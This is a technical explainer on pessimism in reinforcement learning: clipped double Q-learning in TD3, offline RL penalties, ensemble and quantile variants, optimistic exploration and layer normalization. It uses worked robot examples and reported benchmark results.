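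Even for a final choice, a designer may not want a guarantee. Suppose a robot's usual route is worth 5, and the evidence leaves an unfamiliar route equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. A robot that maximizes the lower bound takes the usual route, although the unfamiliar one is worth 8 on average. A Bayesian would object that this gives up an average of 3 for no benefit. That may be reasonable for a hospital that can't risk a worse treatment, but it makes little sense for a company that runs a hundred robots in different warehouses and cares about their total earnings. Buckman and colleagues judge algorithms by their worst-case performance, and acknowledge that it is then "perhaps obvious" to choose a policy with a high worst-case value. A reader who doesn't share that criterion has much less reason to accept the conclusion.

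### What pessimism gained and lost in experiments

Buckman and colleagues compared pessimistic agents with agents that took the data at face value and agents that copied the logged behaviour. On a 64-square grid, they varied the data-collecting policy from random to optimal and the dataset size from one step to 200,000. The results matched the theory. Taking the data at face value worked poorly when the data came from a mostly predictable policy, because many actions then had no data. A penalty based on uncertainty worked well if the data covered the states that good policies visit.

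They then trained neural networks on 500,000 steps from each of four simplified Atari games, using a cruder penalty for departing from the logged behaviour in the pessimistic agents. These agents imitated near-optimal data successfully and improved somewhat on more random data. In Freeway, however, they barely did better than copying, while the agents without a penalty came close to optimal play when the data were moderately random. The Freeway data therefore contained enough information to find a better policy, but the penalty stopped the pessimistic agents from using it.

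This result counts against that particular penalty more than against pessimism in general. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, a penalty for being different does not shrink as data accumulate, so it can block a better policy even with unlimited data. Ensemble disagreement is meant to shrink as an uncertainty penalty does. The game experiments had only three runs per setting and didn't test an ensemble.

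### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The proof guarantees a high return only under the reward that the agent receives in training. But Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimistic agents often do not behave badly even when that reward is wrong. They replaced the rewards in the datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In all, they trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

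In two of the locomotion tasks, hopper and walker2d, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The table shows average episode lengths for two of the algorithms, ATAC and CQL. ATAC trains its critic to assign low values that still fit the data, and CQL pushes down the values of actions outside the data. The "medium" datasets come from a mediocre policy.

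| Algorithm and dataset | In the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper-medium | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| ATAC, walker2d-medium | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| CQL, hopper-medium | 457 | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

With ATAC, the hopper stayed upright longer under all three wrong rewards than under the true one. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with how the data was collected. Recording stops when the robot falls, so falling takes the agent outside the data. A pessimistic agent expects little reward there and prefers behaviour that keeps it within the data for as long as possible, which here means not falling. They call this tendency a survival instinct and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the reward it is given, subject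 to staying within the data.

The effect disappears when staying within the data doesn't require good behaviour. In HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the agent does. On the medium dataset, CQL scored 57 with the true reward and about 43 with each of the wrong ones, and 43 is roughly what copying the data would achieve. On a hopper dataset that mixes many policies, its score fell from 80 with the true reward to between 2 and 8 with the wrong ones. A more varied dataset gives the agent more ways to stay within the data, including bad ones, so its behaviour depends more on the reward.

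Two details of the experiment weaken the headline result. When the researchers used wrong rewards, they removed the final step of each episode, when the agent falls, from the hopper and walker data. This hardly matters for ATAC on hopper-medium, where it lasted 840 steps with the true reward and the same removal. But on data from a random policy, the removal alone raised ATAC's average from 79 steps to 567, which accounts for much of the apparent benefit of wrong rewards there. The researchers also chose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, from up to four settings, using the score under the true reward, so some information about the real task reached the agents.

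The finding still changes how to read benchmark scores, because a pessimistic agent can score well when its penalty keeps it close to useful data, rather than because it has estimated values accurately. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards. The same tendency can do harm if the data favour bad behaviour, since correcting the rewards may not be enough to change what the agent does. None of the five algorithms plans with a learned dynamics model, but the proof also covers MOPO, which does.

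### Where the penalty falls

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of the penalty matters more than its size, at least when the agent has to act in situations it did not see in training. If they are right, designers of such agents should not aim only to use as little pessimism as possible.

Their test case is a two-jointed arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle, a quarter turn apart. In testing, it can be anywhere on the circle. The task is the same from every direction, so the correct values are too. The researchers trained networks to reproduce deliberately lowered values, with the reduction either the same for all four shoulder positions or different between them. The table shows the average test return over 50 runs. The best possible return is about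 1.

| Largest reduction in value | Same for all positions | Different between positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The second-to-last row isolates generalization, because both versions had perfect training returns and still differed by 0.31 in testing. In the bottom row, with the uneven reduction of 10, the arm performed badly even in the training positions, so poor generalization can't be separated from poor training.

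Weltevrede and colleagues also proved that, for very wide networks, a symmetric penalty can be arbitrarily large without harming performance in new positions, as long as the correct action keeps a large enough lead over the others after the penalty. They also constructed cases in which a mild but uneven penalty guarantees failure.

Ensemble disagreement is likely to produce uneven penalties, because it depends on where the data are. Suppose two aisles are mirror images, and the logs contain 1,000 trips through one and 10 through the other. A penalty of 1/√n is 0.03 for the first and 0.32 for the second, although the aisles are equally good. This difference is justified if the robot treats the aisles as unrelated, since it has less data on the second. If the designer knows the aisles are equivalent, the robot can learn about both from all 1,010 trips, and the difference disappears.

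In a separate experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL, an offline algorithm, on data from only one shoulder position. With data of mixed quality, its test return was 0.34. Adding rotated copies of the data raised this to 0.68, and training the policy to give the same output for the original and rotated versions raised it to 0.96. This requires knowing the symmetry beforehand, and they tested it on only one task.

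## Clipped double Q-learning: the smaller of two critics

The most widely used form of the minimum rule is the two-critic version that Fujimoto and colleagues developed for online learning. They named it *clipped double Q-learning* after double Q-learning, an older method that also uses two estimates but does not take their minimum.

### One estimate chooses, the other evaluates

Hado van Hasselt introduced *double Q-learning* in 2010. The agent learns two Q-functions, A and B, from different data. To compute a target for A, it finds the next action a* that A rates highest, but takes the value of that action from B:

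y = r + γQ_B(s′, a*)

A and B swap roles in the targets for B. At the junction with five aisles, each worth 10, A's highest estimate might be 12.5. If B's estimate for that aisle is 9, the target uses 9. B's errors did not affect the choice of aisle, so they cancel out on average and the agent values the junction at 10.

When the aisles differ in value, the method underestimates the value of the best one. If one aisle is worth 10, the rest are worth 9, and A picks the best aisle half the time, B's value for A's choice averages 9.5.

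*Double DQN* later applied the idea to neural networks without training a second critic. Deep Q-learning already used a *target network*, a lagging copy of the critic that supplies the values in the targets so that they don't shift with every training step. In Double DQN, the current network chooses the next action and the target network evaluates it. On 49 Atari games, this cut overestimation by a factor of three to five and raised the median score by 20%, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

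### Why actor-critic algorithms needed more

Fujimoto and colleagues tried both remedies in actor-critic learning. In their version of Double DQN, the current actor chose the next action and the target critic evaluated it. This version overestimated values about as much as DDPG, which had no remedy. Because an actor changes slowly, the current and target critics stay very similar, so the target critic repeats most of the errors the actor has learned to exploit.

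Their version of double Q-learning had two actors and two critics. Each actor learned from its own critic, and the other critic evaluated its choices. This reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. Both critics learned from the same stored transitions, and each used the other's estimates in its targets, so their errors were not independent.

Suppose actor 1 picks an action that critic 1 values at 12 and critic 2 at 13. Because actor 1 learned to pick actions that critic 1 rates highly, 12 is probably already too high, yet double Q-learning would use critic 2's estimate of 13 in the target. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore capped critic 2's estimate at critic 1's by taking the minimum of the two. The target is then never higher than it would be using critic 1 alone.

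### One update, step by step

The resulting algorithm, TD3, adds the minimum and two other changes to DDPG. To save computation, it has a single actor and trains both critics on the same target:

y = r + γ · min(Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′))

Here Q′₁ and Q′₂ are the target networks of the two critics. Suppose the warehouse robot steers with a number between −1 and 1, and one of its moves takes it from a corridor to the junction with a reward of 0. The junction is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, so the correct value of the move is 9. TD3 repeats these steps:

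1. The robot takes the actor's action plus a little random noise and stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay buffer*, a memory of past experience.
2. The algorithm draws 100 stored transitions at random. One of them is the move from the corridor to the junction.
3. A lagging copy of the actor proposes a steering value of 0.30 at the junction. TD3 adds random noise of at most 0.5 in either direction, here 0.08, so a′ is 0.38. The noise keeps a narrow spike in a critic's estimates from dominating the target.
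4. The target critics value this action at 12 and 9.5. The algorithm takes the lower value, so y = 0 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55.
5. It trains both critics towards 8.55. If they currently value the corridor move at 10 and 8, training lowers the first estimate and raises the second.
6. On every second step, it adjusts the actor to increase critic 1's value for the actor's choices. It then moves each target network 0.5% of the way towards its current counterpart.

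If the next state is a failure, such as a fall, the target is just r. With critic 1 alone, the target for the corridor move would be 10.8, which is 1.8 too high, while taking the minimum of the two critics gives a target that is 0.45 too low.

The minimum limits how much of critic 1's overestimate reaches the targets and, through them, the critics' later estimates. It doesn't directly stop the actor from choosing an action that critic 1 overestimates, because the actor update uses only critic 1. SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, usually takes the minimum in both the targets and the actor update, as *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (Hwang and Hong, 2025) describes.

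### What clipping contributed in the 2018 tests

Fujimoto and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with the returns their policies earned and found that clipping greatly reduced the overestimation they had measured in DDPG. They also tested TD3 with the minimum removed or replaced and everything else unchanged. The table shows average returns over ten runs of a million steps each. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot has to run.

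| Version of TD3 | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the minimum | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without it | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

Removing the minimum reduced the return by 80% in Ant and by about 44% in Hopper and Walker2d, but made almost no difference in HalfCheetah. Adding only the minimum to a well-tuned DDPG raised the return from 564 to 3,819 in Ant but lowered it from 8,401 to 6,470 in HalfCheetah. It hardly changed the return in Hopper, where the minimum therefore helped mainly in combination with TD3's other two changes, the noise in step 3 and the less frequent actor updates in step 6.

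Later algorithms score far higher on these tasks, but the 2018 results still matter because they isolate the effect of taking the minimum and show that its usefulness depends on the task.

### Is underestimation the safer error?

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledged that the minimum may cause underestimation, but considered this "far preferable" to overestimation. The actor avoids underestimated actions, so their errors don't set off the feedback loop between actor and critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes underestimation as usually less dangerous, although it may slow improvement.

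The argument assumes that the agent doesn't need the action it avoids. Suppose the robot's usual route is worth 5 and another is worth 6, but the critics' estimate for the better one is 4. The robot never chooses that route, so the estimate of 4 doesn't spread to earlier states, but their targets are all based on 5 when they should be based on 6. The robot also collects little data that could correct the mistake.

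The argument also applies only to actions the actor rejects. The minimum lowers the value of the chosen action too, and that value does enter the targets. In the worked update, the junction's value dropped to 9.5 even though the robot was going there, and the error passed into the corridor's value.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that clipped double Q-learning converges to the optimal values when they are stored in a table. Each update moves both estimates the same fraction of the way to a shared target, so the gap between them shrinks. With a step of 10% and a target of 8.55, estimates of 10 and 8 become 9.855 and 8.055, and the gap falls from 2 to 1.8. Once the gap closes, taking the minimum has no effect and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. But the proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so it does not cover an agent that permanently avoids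 a good action.

Lan and colleagues tested the effect of underestimation in a task where the agent could stop at once for a reward of 0 or continue to a second state with eight actions, whose noisy rewards all had the same distribution. When the average reward there was positive, double Q-learning underestimated the second state so much that it settled on stopping, while ordinary Q-learning was the fastest to learn to continue. When the average was negative, every method learned to stop, and double Q-learning did so fastest. Whether overestimation or underestimation was better therefore depended on whether the uncertain region was worth visiting.

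Low estimates can also sustain themselves. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu et al., 2021) considers an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 1.1 per step or leave for a place that pays 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Each estimate has a random error of up to 1. If the agent values its current state at 110, staying looks better by 10, a gap too large for the errors to reverse. But if it values that state at only 100.16, staying looks better by just 0.26, because the estimate for staying is built on the same low value. The errors then make the agent leave 38% of the time. Averaging the values of staying and leaving at those odds gives about 100.16 again, so the low estimate appears to be correct.

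This example uses double Q-learning, and Ren and colleagues show that clipped double Q-learning has the same problem in a slightly modified example. The low estimate isn't necessarily permanent, but it can seriously slow learning. Ren and colleagues left open whether ordinary Q-learning can get stuck in this way.

### Finer control over the bias

If bias in either direction can do harm, a designer may want to adjust it. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan et al.) does this by changing the number of estimators. In the junction calculation above, the bias went from positive to negative as that number grew. The method updates one randomly chosen estimator at a time with its own sample of past transitions, which makes the estimators nearly independent but leaves each with less data. Under the assumptions of Lan et al.'s analysis, the minimum of two estimators that split the data is a third noisier than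 a single estimator trained on all of it. With eight or more estimators, the minimum is less noisy than the single estimator.

"Maxmin Q-learning: Controlling the Estimation Bias of Q-learning" tests its method on Mountain Car, where a car has to reach a hilltop in as few steps as possible, with noise added to the rewards. At the highest noise level, ordinary Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, while Maxmin Q-learning remained much more stable. The paper also considers averaging the estimates, which never removes the bias completely because the average of several overestimates is still an overestimate. Its experiments on seven games tried between two and nine estimators and used the best number for each game.

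REDQ, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, introduced, separates the size of the ensemble from the degree of pessimism. It trains a larger ensemble but takes the minimum over a small random subset M for each target:

y = r + γ · min of Qᵢ(s′, a′) over the members i in M

If the critics' errors are independent, taking the minimum over two critics from a larger ensemble lowers the estimate only as much as an ensemble of two would. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when the ensemble and the subset both have two critics, the method is much like clipped double Q-learning.

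REDQ trains its critics many times per environment step so that the agent needs fewer steps. Chen and colleagues reported that it matched or beat a leading model-based algorithm on standard simulated control tasks, with fewer parameters and less running time. They attribute this result to the frequent updates, the ensemble of critics, and the use of the minimum over a subset of them.

In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) object that the minimum is coarse, because pessimism can only be adjusted by adding or removing a whole critic, and wasteful, because it ignores every estimate but the lowest. In their method, *truncated quantile critics* (TQC), each critic predicts a range of possible returns as 25 numbers instead of a single average. The algorithm pools the numbers from five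 critics, drops the highest few and uses the rest as the target. Dropping an average of two per critic removes 10 of 125, or 8%.

TQC beat TD3 and SAC on all five tasks. In Ant, it scored 8,010, compared with 5,680 for TD3 and 6,160 for SAC. It also used larger networks and took over three times as long to train as SAC, so truncation doesn't account for the whole gain. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose how many of the highest quantile estimates to drop separately for each task. The best choice was five per critic in Hopper, two in Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and none in HalfCheetah, where the target is a plain average without any pessimism.

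As a side effect, truncation also penalizes randomness in outcomes, which the minimum over ordinary critics does not. Suppose an aisle earns 90 on one trip in ten and nothing on the others. Its average is 9, and ordinary critics with enough data would agree on that. Dropping the top 8% of its outcomes would lower the average to about 2.

### Replacing the minimum, or adding to it

Researchers are still proposing new targets, and many use clipped double Q-learning as a starting point or a baseline. Hwang and Hong replace the second critic with a network that predicts a deliberately low value V(s′) for each state, and mix it with the single remaining critic:

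y = r + γ[(1 − ω)Q(s′, a′) + ωV(s′)]

They train V with a squared error that counts 99 times as much when V is above the critic's value for a stored action as when it is below. V therefore settles at a *low expectile*, close to the lowest value of any action in that state. The table shows their results for versions of DDPG and TD3 with ω = 0.2, averaged over five runs.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Ant | Average of five tasks |
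|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 11,661 | 303 | 3,433 |
| DDPG with the minimum | 10,279 | 3,541 | 5,193 |
| DDPG with the expectile | 10,755 | 5,248 | 5,855 |
| TD3 | 10,401 | 4,316 | 5,659 |
| TD3 with the expectile instead of the minimum | 11,282 | 4,687 | 5,940 |

The minimum alone raised DDPG's average by half, and the expectile added another 13%. In TD3, the expectile raised the average by only 5%, which is small compared with the differences between runs. As in 2018, the minimum greatly raised the score in Ant and lowered it in HalfCheetah.

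The expectile measures something different from critic disagreement. If the junction has a good aisle worth 10 and a dead end worth 0, and the critic's estimates of both are exact, the mixed target for the junction can still be about 8. Hwang and Hong defend this as caution about taking the wrong action by accident, which may suit a drone in gusty wind but doesn't help an agent that reliably takes the good aisle.

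*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the bias separately for each action, since an equal bias on all of them would leave their ranking unchanged. It mixes the targets of Q-learning and double Q-learning, giving double Q-learning a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The weight is higher when an action's predicted returns vary more than those of the alternatives. On ten Atari games, the mixture was more stable than either method alone. On simulated control tasks, it also improved on both but was "not competitive with clipping".

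Other variants try to offset the underestimation that clipping causes. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) replaces the minimum in SAC with a weighted average of the lower and higher estimates. For estimates of 12 and 9.5, equal weights would give 10.75. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) reviews methods including DARC, which uses a similar average, and GD3, which adds a learned positive term. For problems with discrete actions, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) moves the bias smoothly from negative to positive by changing how much data two Q-functions share. It warns that underestimation can slow learning and do more harm than overestimation, the opposite of the 2018 argument.

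Some recent algorithms keep the minimum and add further pessimism. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) subtract α times the critics' standard deviation from the minimum. With estimates of 12 and 9.5 and α = 0.2, the target value falls from 9.5 to 9.25. This setting of α raised the average score across six tasks by 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC. However, they averaged the best score from each of only five runs, and some baseline results varied widely. TD3 scored 3,800 in Ant with a standard deviation of 4,100, so some of its runs probably failed, and preventing such failures may account for much of the gain. Adding the same penalty to SAC lowered its score in Ant from 6,300 to 4,500.

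Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, also use the minimum of two critics. Each critic predicts how uncertain the return is, and the algorithm subtracts a random multiple of that uncertainty before taking the minimum. It also gives uncertain transitions less weight in training. Over ten runs on six tasks, the algorithm scored an average of 5,792, compared with 4,127 for SAC and 4,358 for TD3. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the weighting. In Walker2d, performance was stable over a moderate range of penalties, but training became unstable with the largest one.

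*D2 Actor Critic* (2025) applies clipping to critics that predict a distribution of returns. It uses the full distribution from the critic with the lower average, which keeps the amount of pessimism close to TD3's.

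## When the minimum discourages exploration

An online agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find better ones. The minimum rule lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, so it can keep the agent from collecting the data it needs to evaluate them.

### How a low estimate persists

Suppose a warehouse robot's usual route is worth 5 and a new route is worth 6, but its two critics value the new route at 7 and 4. If the robot uses the minimum, 4, it stays on its usual route and gets no data to correct that estimate. A robot that used the mean, 5.5, would try the new route, earn 6 and train both critics towards 6. Once both estimates were above 5, a robot using the minimum would choose the new route too.

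Two things can lead the agent to try an action that its critics underestimate. The critics are neural networks, so training on data from other actions may change their estimates for the untried one. Most algorithms also add random noise to the agent's actions, which makes it try some actions with low estimates. Noise is more likely to be enough when the better action is close to the one the agent usually takes.

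### A false peak

*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which noise is not enough, called *pessimistic underexploration*. The paper's illustration plots the value of one continuous action in a single state. The table adds invented numbers and uses the robot's steering as the action. Lower settings turn the robot further left.

| Steering | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Minimum | Maximum | True value |
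|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.30 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| 0.20 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The robot starts with a broad policy centred on 0.40. The minimum rises to the left, so the actor shifts the policy's centre left until it reaches 0.30. The minimum peaks there, although the true value keeps rising further left. The policy then narrows, because every action away from the peak has a lower estimate. If its standard deviation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.025, the robot goes from steering at 0.20 or below on 16% of its visits to doing so about once in 30,000 visits.

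SAC gives the agent a bonus for varied actions, which stops the spread from shrinking to nothing. But Ciosek and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the agent needs extra exploration around a false peak and the bonus only adds a little everywhere. Some of the remaining exploration is also wasted, because the noise is symmetric and half of it sends the robot back towards 0.40, where it already has data.

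They looked for false peaks in SAC agents learning the Ant task. They drew six states at random and plotted the minimum of the critics along a random direction from the policy's average action. In one of the six, a narrow policy sat on a peak of the minimum. This is thin evidence, because the plots omit the true values needed to show that the peak was false, and six states are too few to tell how common the pattern is.

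### Collecting data with an optimistic policy

Their remedy, *Optimistic Actor-Critic* (OAC), separates the policy that the agent learns from the policy that collects its data. The first is the *target policy*, which the agent will use once training is over. The *exploration policy* exists only to choose actions during training. OAC works as follows:

1. In each new state, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the two critics' estimates and forms an upper bound, μ + βσ. With β = 1 this is the higher of the two estimates. The experiments used values above 4.
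2. It finds the direction in which a small change to the target policy's average action would raise the upper bound fastest. In the table, that direction is left.
3. It shifts the target policy's action distribution in that direction without changing its spread. A limit δ on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, determines the size of the shift. For a single control, it is √(2δ) standard deviations.
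4. It samples an action from the shifted distribution, carries it out and stores the transition.
5. It trains both critics on targets that use the minimum, as in TD3, and trains the target policy on a lower bound.

In one experiment √(2δ) was 3.69. With a standard deviation of 0.025, a shift of 3.69 standard deviations would move the robot's steering from about 0.30 to about 0.21. The robot would find that actions near 0.21 are worth about 11, both critics would move towards that value, and the false peak would disappear. The upper bound never enters a Bellman target, so it can affect the critics only through the data the agent collects.

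Ciosek and colleagues compared OAC with SAC on five simulated control tasks. The clearest gain was on Humanoid, the hardest task, where OAC scored 5,033 and SAC 4,586, with 90% confidence intervals of ±147 and ±117. OAC was somewhat better on Ant, had the best final score on Hopper and matched SAC on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah runs varied too much to tell which method was better.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimism, because OAC's target policy was also more pessimistic than SAC's. OAC subtracted about 2.5 or 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the experiment, whereas the minimum of two critics subtracts one. A more direct test kept the shifted exploration policy but based the shift on the lower bound instead of the upper one. Using the upper bound worked better on Humanoid and made little or no difference on the other four tasks.

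Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction*, suspected that OAC's gains were small because its exploration policy has to stay close to a pessimistic one. They removed the limit and trained a separate exploration network to maximize the upper bound. The stored data then came from a policy very different from the target policy, so they weighted each transition by an estimate of how often the target policy would produce it, relative to its share of the stored data. Over five runs per task, the method beat both OAC and SAC on four of the same five tasks, including Ant, and tied with OAC on HalfCheetah. Without the weights, scores fell substantially on three tasks and somewhat on the other two, so the benefit of bolder exploration depended on correcting for the data it produced.

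### Adjusting pessimism during training

Another approach keeps a single policy and changes the amount of pessimism during training. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism* (TOP), which Moskovitz and others introduced in 2021, treats the choice as a *bandit* problem. The algorithm picks a level of pessimism, observes the reward the agent earns in an episode, and becomes more likely to pick levels that do well. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested a version with two levels, the mean of two critics and their minimum.

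*Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) aims for unbiased estimates instead. Its method, *Generalized Pessimism Learning* (GPL), subtracts β times the average gap between critics from their mean. For estimates of 12 and 9.5, β = 0.5 gives the minimum, 9.5, while β = 0.2 gives 10.25 and β = 0 gives the mean, 10.75. GPL raises β when the Bellman targets are higher on average than the critics' current estimates for stored actions, and reduces it when they are lower. Early in training, it biases the estimates upwards to encourage exploration.

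To justify a changing β, Cetin and Celiktutan recorded the bias of two simple variants of SAC over ten runs each. The bias differed between tasks, algorithms, stages of training and even runs that differed only in random seed, so no fixed penalty could have removed it in every case. They also cite the TOP paper's finding that the effect of a given penalty varies greatly from task to task. With GPL, SAC reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than without it.

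GPL assumes that the critics' estimates for stored actions are right on average. If the critics had already been fitted to inflated targets, their estimates would match those targets and the algorithm would detect no bias to correct. TOP avoids this assumption by evaluating each level of pessimism by the reward it leads to, but episode rewards are noisy, and the bandit can only choose from a short list of levels.

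### Normalization as a substitute for the minimum

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues asked whether agents need any of these forms of pessimism if their networks are better behaved. They started with SAC and varied three parts of it:

- **The value estimate:** the plain estimate, the minimum, TOP or GPL.
- **The critic network:** a plain network, *layer normalization* (which rescales the outputs of each layer), *spectral normalization* (which caps how much a layer can stretch its input) or *weight decay* (which keeps the weights small).
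- **The ability to keep learning:** no measure, periodic resets of all weights, a different activation function or a different optimizer.

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. They ran each design ten times on each of 14 tasks, seven from the DeepMind Control suite (mostly locomotion) and seven robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. They did this with both 2 and 16 updates per environment step, for a total of about 18,000 runs. To measure overestimation, they subtracted the average return of five rollouts in the real simulator from the critic's estimate.

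Layer normalization and spectral normalization reduced overestimation more than the minimum, TOP or GPL did. When an agent used network regularization or resets, adding pessimism generally lowered its score. TOP was a partial exception and did well on the DeepMind tasks, while GPL was the least reliable of the three on both suites. GPL's own paper reports a much more favourable result.

A little algebra shows how layer normalization can have this effect. It subtracts the average from a layer's outputs and divides them by their standard deviation. If there are 256 outputs, their squares then always add up to 256, so as a vector z they have length 16. (Real networks usually also learn a scale and an offset, left out here.) Suppose the critic's value is a weighted sum of these outputs. Then

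Q(s, a) = w · z + b, so |Q(s, a) − b| ≤ 16‖w‖

If the weights w have length 0.5, every action's value is within 8 of b, however unfamiliar the action is. In a plain network, the outputs can keep growing as the input moves away from the data, and the value grows with them.

Normalization also weakens the feedback through the Bellman target. Suppose a training step changes only w and raises Q(s, a) by 1. The next state's value rises by (z · z′)/(z · z), where z′ is the vector of outputs for the next state and action. In a plain network, z′ can point in the same direction as z but be twice as long. The next state's value then rises by 2, and with γ = 0.99 the target rises by 1.98, so the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. If both vectors have the same length, the next state's value rises by at most 1 and the target by at most 0.99.

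Neither calculation guarantees accurate values, because w can still grow during training and an error of 8 may be large. But the limit applies equally to high and low estimates and, unlike the minimum, doesn't single out actions on which the critics disagree. It therefore gives the agent no particular reason to avoid those actions.

### BRO

In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) built on this result with BRO, a version of SAC that uses the mean of two critics instead of their minimum. Its critics have about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as usual, and use layer normalization, weight decay and periodic resets. As in OAC, a second actor collects the data by maximizing an upper bound on the value.

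The table compares three critic networks on simulated dog tasks, which are among the hardest in the DeepMind suite. All three versions keep the rest of BRO the same, including its use of the mean of the critics' estimates.

| Critic network | Final return | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's network, with layer normalization | 764 | 58 |
| Network with spectral normalization | 74 | 154 |
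| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 |

Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 a true value can't exceed 100, apart from SAC's bonus for varied actions. The plain network's estimates were therefore too high by a factor of at least roughly a thousand. Spectral normalization made the estimates far more moderate, but the agent learned even less and its critics still missed their targets by a wide margin, so curbing overestimation was not enough on these tasks.

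BRO's network also has *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past it, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of layer normalization. But in a separate test on ten tasks, a simple five-layer network with layer normalization did about as well as BRO's on average, and the skip connections mattered mainly for the dog.

Across 40 tasks from three suites, with ten runs each, BRO reached at least 80% of the best possible score on 33 tasks within a million steps. SR-SAC, a version of SAC with resets and 32 updates per step, did so on 18. In ablations that changed one component at a time on ten of the tasks, restoring the minimum was one of the three most harmful changes, along with shrinking the critics and cutting the updates per step from ten to one. Removing the optimistic actor lowered performance by only about 10%. In BRO, at least, pessimistic targets hurt performance more than the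 lack of a special exploration policy did.

### Small actors

Developers may want a small actor because only the actor has to run on the finished robot. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) found that taking the minimum is especially harmful when the actor is small. They trained SAC on DeepMind Control tasks with critics of the usual size and actors with 32%, 5% or 1% of the usual number of weights. As the actor shrank, scores and the critics' value estimates fell, and the actor's choices became less varied.

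Poor data explained much of the drop in performance with smaller actors, though a small network might also be unable to represent a good policy. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained actors on each other's data. A full-sized actor did worse when it learned from data a smaller one had collected, and the smallest actor generally improved on the hardest-hit tasks when it learned from a full-sized actor's data for part of the training.

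They then replaced the minimum of the two critics with the mean or the maximum, both in the targets and in the actor's training. This restored much of the lost performance. On the hopper-hop task, a small actor trained this way sometimes beat the full-sized one trained with the minimum. The mean also helped when they kept the actor at full size but hid two-thirds of its inputs.

Layer normalization, spectral normalization, weight decay and resets did not work as substitutes. They often raised the value estimates but did little to improve the scores. This may be because the agents still used the minimum, so they penalized disagreement between the critics and avoided unfamiliar actions. Mastikhina and colleagues did not test that explanation. Most of their experiments used SAC with default settings on one suite, and the gains were smaller when the agent learned from images.

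### Where clipping still helps

These studies don't show that every online agent should drop the minimum. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that clipping is effective for locomotion in the DeepMind suite but significantly hurts performance on MetaWorld's robot-arm tasks. Even within the DeepMind suite, clipping lowered scores on a hopping task whatever else the agent used, and on a four-legged running task unless the agent also had resets or layer normalization.

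Layer normalization is not a universal substitute either. It did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization worked better. In a small test with agents that learn from images, with three runs per task, adding layer normalization raised the score from 75 to 116 on the hopping task but lowered it from 173 to 88 on a task that involves swinging up a two-link pendulum.

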